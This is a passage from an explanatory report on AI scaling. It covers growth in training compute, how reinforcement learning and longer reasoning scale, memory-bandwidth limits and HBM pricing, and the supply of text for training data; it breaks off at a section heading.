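The formula can't predict which abilities will appear, because it gives only the average loss over all kinds of text. Two models can have the same loss even if one is better at French and the other at arithmetic. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) explains that scale may also improve some areas more than others. On a few tasks, larger models do worse. The formula also doesn't give the loss at which a model will start to write working programs, so researchers have to train the model and test it.

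Another approach relates compute directly to test scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates a score near the top of the range that models achieved. Models with similar compute can score very differently, so the estimate is a better guide to what a laboratory could achieve with a given amount of compute than to how any particular model will score.

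### How fast has training compute grown?

Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months and a hundredfold increase a little under three years. If laboratories used all the added compute for pretraining and changed nothing else, the reducible error would halve about every three years.

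Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. Each year, the number of chips in a leading training run grew 1.69-fold, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. For example, if one run used 10,000 chips for 60 days, a typical run a year later would use 16,900 chips for 92 days, and each chip would be 41% faster, giving about 3.6 times the compute.

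These factors multiply, so their shares of the growth are calculated from their logarithms. More chips account for about 40%, longer runs for a third and better chips for the rest. The combined growth is lower than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly over the same period, partly because many models lack at least one of the three figures. Longer runs can't keep adding to growth forever, because at some point it makes more sense to wait for better chips and methods.

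Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth in training compute since 2020. Many of the underlying figures are much less certain, because developers now publish little about how they train their models. The confidence labels in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* range from accurate within a factor of 3 to within a factor of 30. When a developer discloses the parameters and tokens, or the chips and training time, compute is simple to calculate. Otherwise Epoch AI often has to estimate it from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on inference compute. Epoch AI's list of the largest models has no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's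 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual estimates because an error at one end is spread over many years. If the latest estimates were all three times too high and the 2020 estimates were right, the true growth over six years would be about 4.2-fold a year instead of fivefold.

The evidence is thinnest for the most recent models. The largest training run on Epoch AI's summary page is for Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025, and it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, although leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new and larger tier. Spending is easier to track. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and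 Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But these totals include research and serving customers as well as final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that, at three companies, final training runs were a small share even of research spending.

The largest training runs also don't always produce the best models. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have meant about 56 times as much. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI thought the model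 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Smaller training runs could produce better models partly because algorithms and data improved, and partly because developers had found two other ways to use compute.

### Reinforcement learning

A model can learn something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before a program marks the final answer right or wrong. Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But it can lead a model to solutions that no one has written down.

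The first large study of how this scales is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, they gave the model 1,000 problems that it hadn't trained on, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share it got right. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

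pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the start is the pass rate before any of that training. The ceiling is the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model has a start of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, an M of 2,000 GPU-hours and an s of 1. It passes 40% of the problems after 2,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 20,000 and just under 60% after 200,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points and the second adds 3.

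Khatri and colleagues tested whether the curve could predict later results. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continued the run to 100,000, and the later results were close to the curve. The same was true of a larger model when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to about 45,000.

They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as the order of the practice problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Some recipes were ahead with little compute but had lower ceilings, so researchers can pick the wrong recipe from a small trial unless they estimate the whole curve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that was later updated, reports that a larger model helped most,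 matching the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

These predictions are good evidence that reinforcement learning can scale smoothly, but they cover a narrow range. Each extends an existing run to two or three times its compute, whereas developers want to predict new runs many times larger. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, and adding compute meant repeating the training problems. The ceiling may therefore depend partly on that collection, and harder or more varied problems might raise it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate also follow predictable power laws as compute grows.

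Ord's estimates of the compute required are much less encouraging. They start from two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. On a logarithmic scale, the reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. This roughly fits a later OpenAI chart, in which a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

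Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Other researchers had estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, matching one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

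At first, scaling up reinforcement learning still improved models with little extra compute because it started so small. If it goes from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, the total rises by only about 9%. Once it equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the period of scaling reinforcement learning with little extra compute was nearly over. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI similarly forecast that growth in compute for reasoning training, then tenfold every three to five months, would slow to about fourfold a year once that compute caught up with the rest of training.

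The millionfold figure combines several rough estimates, and the o1 charts had no numbers on their compute axes. Epoch AI agreed that the early gains took little compute but thought they were larger. It estimated that tripling the compute for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, had been at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and that reasoning methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

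Progress didn't slow in the year after Ord's warning. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This is consistent with Ord's view, since he expected further gains to come from longer reasoning. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend, so outsiders can't separate the two effects.

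### Longer reasoning

A trained model can also use more compute by writing more reasoning before it answers. It can break a problem into steps, check its work and try another method if the first fails. Ord found that a hundredfold increase in inference compute often takes a model from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark, as it did for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Performance levels off sooner for some combinations of model, method and benchmark.

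How much capability a model gains from more computing power depends on its training. In Ord's analysis of early reasoning models, reinforcement learning raised scores somewhat even when the amount of reasoning stayed the same, but the bigger gain came from enabling models to use about 30 times as much reasoning productively.

Developers train a model once, but longer reasoning takes more compute every time someone uses the model. The earlier model with 100 billion parameters needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. With a hundred times as much reasoning, an answer takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and 300 million such answers use as much compute as the training did.

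Whether to train a model more or let it reason longer therefore depends on how much people will use it. If 100 times the training is worth 1,000 times the inference, then 10 times the training is worth about 32 times the inference. For the same model, 10 times the training would take an extra 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Writing 32 times as many tokens would instead take about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP more per answer than running the larger model. On these rough figures, longer reasoning uses less total compute up to about 10 billion answers, after which more training does. Long reasoning makes sense for a few very hard problems.

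Demand for this kind of computing is growing quickly. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated on its *AI scaling* page that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. In November it reported that the capacity to run AI agents, which write many tokens on long tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A result that takes expensive reasoning today may therefore soon be cheap.

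## Do memory and data movement limit AI as much as arithmetic does?

Scaling laws measure computation in FLOP, but a chip can do arithmetic only on numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and those units. Arithmetic is usually the main limit when a laboratory trains a large model, but memory bandwidth usually matters more when the finished model writes an answer. Fast memory is now scarce and expensive.

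### Moravec's one-second rule

In 1998, Moravec noticed that computers had kept about the same balance between memory and speed throughout their history. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second. Medium-sized computers in 1980 had a million bytes and did a million calculations a second, and supercomputers in 1990 had a billion bytes and did a billion. Dividing memory by speed gives roughly the time a computer takes to run once through its memory. At one megabyte per MIPS (million instructions per second), that time is one second.

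Buyers kept to this ratio of memory to speed by spending each additional dollar on whichever would help more. The 1984 Macintosh had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, a ratio of a quarter of a second. It seemed very fast but could run only small programs. The last Macintosh with the same speed had four megabytes, a ratio of eight seconds, and Moravec called it intolerably slow.

Moravec's estimate for the brain had the same ratio of one megabyte per MIPS. He estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS and its memory at 100 million megabytes, assuming that each of its 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte. The match is weak evidence because the one byte was a guess. Moravec also knew of exceptions to the ratio, such as audio and video processors, which had many MIPS per megabyte.

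AI chips are a much more extreme exception. Nvidia lists its current Rubin chip with 288 gigabytes of memory and a speed of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Moravec's ratio is therefore

288 × 10⁹ bytes / (4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) = 0.000072 seconds

That is about 1/14,000 of one second. It would take 347 of these chips to provide the memory that Moravec thought a brain needed, and together they would do 14,000 times the arithmetic he thought it needed.

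Reading all 288 gigabytes of the chip's memory takes 15 milliseconds, not 72 microseconds, because its bandwidth is 19.2 terabytes per second. In that time, the chip could do 208 FLOP for every byte it reads.

Part of the change comes from the units. Moravec's instructions included steps such as fetching a number, comparing two numbers or jumping to another part of the program, while a FLOP is only an arithmetic operation. Rubin also reaches its top speeds only when it multiplies large blocks of numbers. Nvidia lists 130 trillion FLOP per second for 32-bit arithmetic, which gives a ratio of 2.2 milliseconds. For 4-bit arithmetic in training, it lists 35,000 trillion, which gives 8 microseconds. The ratio has fallen by a factor of 450 to 120,000, depending on which operations are counted.

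### Writing one token at a time

Whether memory or arithmetic limits a program depends on how much work it does with each byte it loads. The number of FLOP per byte is the program's arithmetic intensity. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use it in the roofline model, which gives the highest speed a chip can reach:

speed = the smaller of P and B × I

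P is the chip's peak FLOP per second, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the program's arithmetic intensity. The speed rises with intensity and then levels off. For Rubin at 16-bit precision, it levels off at 208 FLOP per byte, and faster arithmetic doesn't speed up programs with a lower intensity than that.

Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes, so they fit on one Rubin chip. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read every parameter and do about two FLOP with each, an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte. The arithmetic takes 35 microseconds, but the reading takes 7.3 milliseconds. The chip can therefore write at most 137 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with the same memory and a hundredth of the arithmetic speed could write just as fast.

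Serving many users at once makes much better use of the chip, because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone's next token. With 100 users, the intensity is therefore about 100. If the chip had to read only parameters, memory and arithmetic would be in balance at 208 users.

But the model also has to look back over each user's conversation. To avoid repeating work, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, called the key-value cache:

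cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each, so at two bytes per number, each token takes about 328,000 bytes of cache. By Patel and Singh's figures, a conversation of about 4,000 tokens needs 1.3 gigabytes and one of 128,000 tokens needs 42.9 gigabytes. Every user has a separate cache, and the chip reads all of it for each new token. The table gives upper limits for one Rubin chip.

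| Users | Tokens of context each | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 141 GB | 136 | 136 |
| 110 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 67 | 7,300 |
| 3 | 128,000 | 269 GB | 71 | 214 |

With 110 users, the chip produces 54 times as many tokens in total as with one user, while each user waits only twice as long. The memory is then full, and the chip reads all of it at each step, which takes 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only about 4 milliseconds. When conversations are long, the memory has room for just three users, and total output falls to 1/34 of its level with short conversations. Developers spread large models over many chips, which adds memory but also adds communication between chips.

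Reading a prompt is different because the chip can process all its tokens together and use each parameter many times. Pretraining works the same way, so arithmetic is usually the limit there. Reinforcement learning brings the memory problem into training because the model has to write its attempts one token at a time. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that reasoning models make the memory problem worse because they write long sequences before they answer.

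### Is the gap still widening?

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, trace the term "memory wall" to a 1995 paper by William Wulf and Sally McKee, who predicted that processor speed would grow faster than memory speed. Gholami and colleagues found that, every two years for about 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold.

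Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, expect the gap to keep growing. They report that 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's chips became 80 times faster between 2012 and 2022 and memory bandwidth only 17 times greater. But the newest chip doesn't fit that pattern at 16-bit precision. The specifications that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) list in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* give these ratios for older chips:

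| Nvidia chip | Peak FLOP per byte of memory bandwidth, 16-bit |
|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 139 |
| A100 (2020) | 202 |
| H100 (2022) | 296 |
| Rubin (2026) | 208 |

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed doubled from the V100 to the H100, and on Rubin it is back to about where it was in 2020. But much of the recent growth in peak speed has come from lower precision. At 4 bits, Rubin does almost nine times as much arithmetic as at 16 bits, but each byte carries only four times as many numbers, so memory falls behind again by a factor of about two.

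In 2025 Nvidia advertised 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the chip, then asked memory makers for speeds well above the industry standard, according to SemiAnalysis. When the chip launched in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported 22 terabytes per second. SemiAnalysis expected the first chips to reach closer to 20 because suppliers were struggling, and Nvidia now lists 19.2.

The industry also gets more bandwidth by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. This total roughly measures the world's capacity to run AI models, although some of the chips may be in storage or retired.

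### Can a training run get too big for its wiring?

A large training run divides its work among many thousands of chips. They process a batch of text, combine their results, adjust the parameters and only then start the next batch. Within a batch, each layer of the model has to wait for the one before it.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run can get before data movement slows it down, if it has to finish in three months. As a laboratory adds chips, each one gets a smaller piece of the work. The arithmetic in a piece shrinks like the volume of a cube, but the data it exchanges with other pieces shrinks only like the cube's surface. Eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. With H100s, efficiency drops noticeably above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold is higher for the older A100s, at 3 × 10²⁸, because the H100 tripled the A100's arithmetic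 speed but only doubled the speed of its network connections.

Past that point a laboratory can still train larger models by wasting more of its hardware. But there is also a limit that no number of chips can overcome, because each step has a minimum duration. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model made of 100 blocks. In each step, every block adds four delays of 9 microseconds, one after another:

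- One step takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds, so three months has room for about 2.2 billion steps.
- At 4 million tokens per batch, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- At 20 tokens per parameter, the model can have 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
- Training it takes 6 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, the largest runs will start to lose efficiency around the end of 2027 and reach the absolute limit in early 2032.

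The weakest assumption is the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond some size, extra text in a batch barely improves the adjustment. Nobody knew how quickly that useful size grows with the model. The limit depends on the square of the batch size, so doubling the batch quadruples the largest possible run. With a formula from the Chinese company DeepSeek, efficiency starts to fall at 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. This wide range makes the dates above very uncertain.

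Hardware has also changed since 2024. In the paper's main scenario, fast links connect groups of only eight chips. If such links could connect any number of H100s, training would stay efficient up to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and if all delays also fell tenfold, up to 5 × 10³¹. Nvidia's Rubin racks move toward this by connecting 72 chips with fast links. Each Rubin chip's connection to the outside network is about 4.5 times as fast as an H100's, a slightly larger gain than in 16-bit arithmetic speed.

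Cost may limit training runs before data movement does. At September 2024 hardware rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars. Data movement is an engineering problem for the next few years of training, but there is little evidence that it imposes a hard limit.

### The shortage of fast memory

AI chips get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of thin memory chips stacked next to the processor. A stack provided 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 and 2,048 with the HBM4 standard in 2026. Ordinary memory usually gets cheaper, but HBM got more expensive even before the shortage. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make.

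High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the largest cost in building an AI chip. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that four large chip designers spent 52% of their component budgets on HBM in early 2024 and 63% in late 2025. Their yearly spending on it rose from about $12 billion to $32 billion.

Memory prices rose unevenly. In early negotiations over 2026 supplies of HBM3e, the previous generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), buyers had more bargaining power and got much lower prices than in 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Then data centers began buying far more ordinary server memory than suppliers expected. The two types of memory compete for the same factory capacity, and TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract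 Prices* (2025) forecast that ordinary server memory would become more profitable than HBM in 2026.

HBM prices were slow to follow because suppliers negotiate them once a year, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains. HBM and ordinary server memory are both types of DRAM. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher. These figures imply that the average DRAM price rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

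HBM buyers now face a price increase too. Industry sources cited by Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, expect prices to more than double. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, cites a Korean newspaper's report that a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack costs $600 and may rise to $1,300. A Rubin chip has eight of these stacks, so its memory would go from $4,800 to $10,400. Large buyers are trying to protect themselves with long-term deals, most of them for three to five years. Memory makers have committed up to 70% of their capacity to such deals, according to Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*.

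TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) projects that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow 50 to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. Rubin has about 60% more bandwidth per gigabyte of memory than the H100. Even if the whole industry switched from the H100 to Rubin in a single year, the bandwidth shipped would grow only about 2.5-fold, so the fourfold growth in total bandwidth will probably slow.

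Chip designers can stretch the supply by using shorter memory stacks. TrendForce reports that Nvidia is considering 8 layers instead of 12 for its next chip, Rubin Ultra. Bandwidth depends on the stack's connections rather than its height, so a shorter stack of the same type can be just as fast. But it holds a third less data, which leaves less room for users' caches.

### Ways around the wall

The easiest remedy is to store numbers with fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama 3 70B shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35, and the limit for a single user rises from 137 tokens a second to about 550. Gholami and colleagues found that 4-bit storage reduces a finished model's accuracy only slightly, but that using even fewer bits is much harder. Most of this gain therefore cannot be repeated.

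Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral 8×7B uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token. All of them have to stay in memory, but for one user the chip reads only 26 gigabytes per token instead of 93. This saving shrinks with many users, because their tokens use different parameters. Sparse models therefore save a lot of arithmetic, but often much less memory traffic.

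Designers have also shrunk the key-value cache. In the original design, each attention head, a part of the model that draws information from earlier text, stores its own keys and values. In newer models, several heads share them. With sharing, Llama 2 70B needs 43 gigabytes of cache for 128,000 tokens, while the much smaller Llama 2 7B, which uses the original design, would need 69. DeepSeek's models compress the keys and values, making the cache about a tenth the size it would be in the original design.

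New hardware could help more, but each option has a drawback. Cerebras and Groq built chips that kept the whole model in very fast memory on the processor. Language models soon outgrew that memory, and Ma and Patterson report that both companies had to add external memory. Nvidia now sells Groq racks to work alongside its Rubin systems, so on-chip memory may be more useful as a supplement to external memory than as a replacement for it.

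Ma and Patterson also suggest stacking flash memory, the kind used in phones, in the same way as HBM. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and could be read at a similar speed. Flash wears out when software writes to it often, so it suits a model's fixed parameters better than a cache that changes with every token. Reading a full stack would take 0.3 seconds, far too long for each token, so flash makes most sense for sparse models that need only a small part of the stack at a time.

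Another approach is to put processors very close to the memory, or even underneath it, because moving data takes a lot of energy. In the older chips for which Patel and Singh give figures, fetching 64 bits from separate memory took hundreds of times as much energy as one arithmetic operation. Ma and Patterson estimate that processing near memory could provide two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt, though stacked chips are harder to cool.

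### People compute more than they can say

Communication also limits what separate minds can do together. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) compares people and machines by how much they compute divided by how much they can communicate, a ratio Lawrence calls the embodiment factor. "Embodiment" here refers to how locked in a mind is and has little to do with sensors or limbs.

| | Computing | Communication | Ratio |
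|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 10¹⁰ FLOP per second | 10⁹ bits per second | 10 |
| Person | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 100 bits per second | 10¹⁶ |

Lawrence argues that this bottleneck shaped human intelligence. People can share only a tiny fraction of their thoughts, so they have to model each other's minds and choose their words carefully. Computers can share nearly everything, which he thinks makes them effective even though they learn inefficiently.

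The figure for people depends on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing speed, but even with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, the human ratio would still be 10¹². For a Rubin chip and its outside network connection, the ratio is about 1,100. That is a hundred times the ratio for Lawrence's desktop computer, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than communication speed, but it is still only about a billionth of the human ratio.

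The clearest consequence is that machines can share what they have learned. A Rubin chip could send the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B over its network connection in under a second. A person speaking at 100 bits per second would need about 355 years to say that much.

The comparison is less fair when machines communicate in words. Llama 3 70B does about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write a token, and a token from its vocabulary carries at most 17 bits. That is 8 billion FLOP per bit, only about 100 times lower than the human ratio calculated from Moravec's brain estimate. AI agents that work together by exchanging text have much the same bottleneck as humans, although they write faster and their developers could let them exchange other data.

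Lawrence's explanation of human intelligence is harder to test. He described the algorithms of 2017 as ignorant of context, and suggested that they lacked the models of other minds that people need because people communicate so slowly. Language models have since become much better at using context by learning to predict what people wrote. Human writing leaves much unsaid, so a model predicts it better if it infers what the writer meant. Even if slow communication did produce this skill in people, a machine can apparently learn much of it from their text without being slow to communicate itself.

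## How much of the progress comes from data, and can the supply keep up?

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply of it grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. But "more data" can mean more tokens, better-chosen tokens or new kinds of data, such as practice tasks that a computer can grade. Developers can run short of web text while the supply of these tasks is still growing.

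### How much text is there?

The best-known estimate is by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study from Epoch AI. They started with the web pages in Google's index, about 250 billion of them. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes / 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their full calculation treats each of these figures as a range and gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

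Much of this text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from other researchers' filtering experiments that developers could train on 10 to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which effectively enlarges the stock. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and using it three times gives 306 trillion. Their published estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because this figure includes repeats, the amount of distinct usable text is probably closer to 100 trillion tokens.

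Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate a single training run would use the whole stock of text in about 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Developers who train small models on extra text would exhaust it sooner.

An earlier version of the forecast from 2022 predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that good training data was about half web text and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, and that repeating text did little harm. The amount of usable text therefore depends partly on technique, so any predicted date for running out is provisional.

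Published training sets have since grown more slowly than the forecast. The largest had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so growth of 2.4-fold a year would have taken them to about 58 trillion in 2026. DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024, which implies growth of about 1.5-fold a year. Starting from 33 trillion tokens, training sets would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028 if they grew 2.4-fold a year, or around the end of 2031 if they grew 1.5-fold. The companies with the strongest models don't publish these figures, so their training sets may be larger. But GPT-5's smaller training run suggests that demand for text probably did slow for a while.

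Other sources of human text wouldn't change these dates much. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimated that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write is even less practical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

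AI companies are also buying printed books from before 2022, up to a million at a time, to get text that no AI wrote (Toohey, 2026, *AI companies are buying up old books*). A million books of 80,000 words each contain about 100 billion tokens, or 0.3% of DeepSeek's training set. Buying them makes sense for the quality of the training data but adds little to its quantity.

Some languages are already short of data. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

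### What repeating text costs

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a common model in which each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is 90%, four passes over a trillion tokens are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 ≈ 3.4 trillion fresh tokens, and even endless passes are worth only 10 trillion. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the main experimental finding, from 2023, that about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, and that worthwhile gains continue until about 16 passes and stop at 40.

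In practice, too many passes make a model worse. It starts to memorize its training text, which doesn't help it predict new text. This is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the damage by training hundreds of models, with up to a billion parameters, on up to 16 passes. They compared each model's loss with the loss that the scaling law predicts if every repeated token were new. Their simplest formula for the difference is

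extra loss = P × R × N/U

R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and P a fitted constant. A larger model overfits sooner because it has more capacity to memorize. In the more detailed formula, each additional pass also does more damage than the last.

Lovelace and colleagues then used each of three formulas to choose a model for the same 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and trained all three models. The losses here are calculated from their published scores.

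| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, which treats repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| The 2023 formula, with diminishing returns | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| The new formula, with overfitting | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

So when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, a larger model with fewer passes can be the better choice.

Developers can also make memorizing harder. Weight decay, a standard technique, pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual amount reduced the overfitting constant by about 70%. Kim and colleagues combined strong weight decay with averaging the predictions of many separately trained models. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, this would match the usual method's results with about a fifth of the data. Their main experiments used only 200 million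 tokens, though, and DeepSeek's training set is 165,000 times larger. Kim and colleagues predict that the saving will persist at larger scales, but it's too early to count on a fivefold saving at DeepSeek's scale.

### Choosing better text

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes filtering in unusual detail. The team's software first identifies each page's language, blocks unwanted web addresses, cleans up individual lines, and removes poor documents and personal information. It also deletes duplicates across all the sources. Three small classifiers, including one that rates how educational a page is, then score 7.75 billion documents. The software converts each score to one of 20 levels and keeps the highest, so a high score from one classifier is enough to put a page in the top group.

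Filtering out some of the training text can improve a model. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the best results came from keeping about 10% of the original web crawl. The Korean company Upstage trained its latest model on 10 trillion tokens, then filtered the same collection much more strictly and trained the model on another trillion tokens from what was left, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

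The best selection of data also depends on the model's size. The K2 Team found that mathematics and instruction-style data helped small models quickly but then stopped helping, while ordinary web text became more useful as models grew. The team tested three candidate mixtures and predicted that the one that worked best in a model with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst in a model with 32 billion. But the predicted gap between the best and worst mixtures was only about two points on the benchmark average. The team got larger gains by adding new and more varied data, most of it written by AI models.

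### Text written by models

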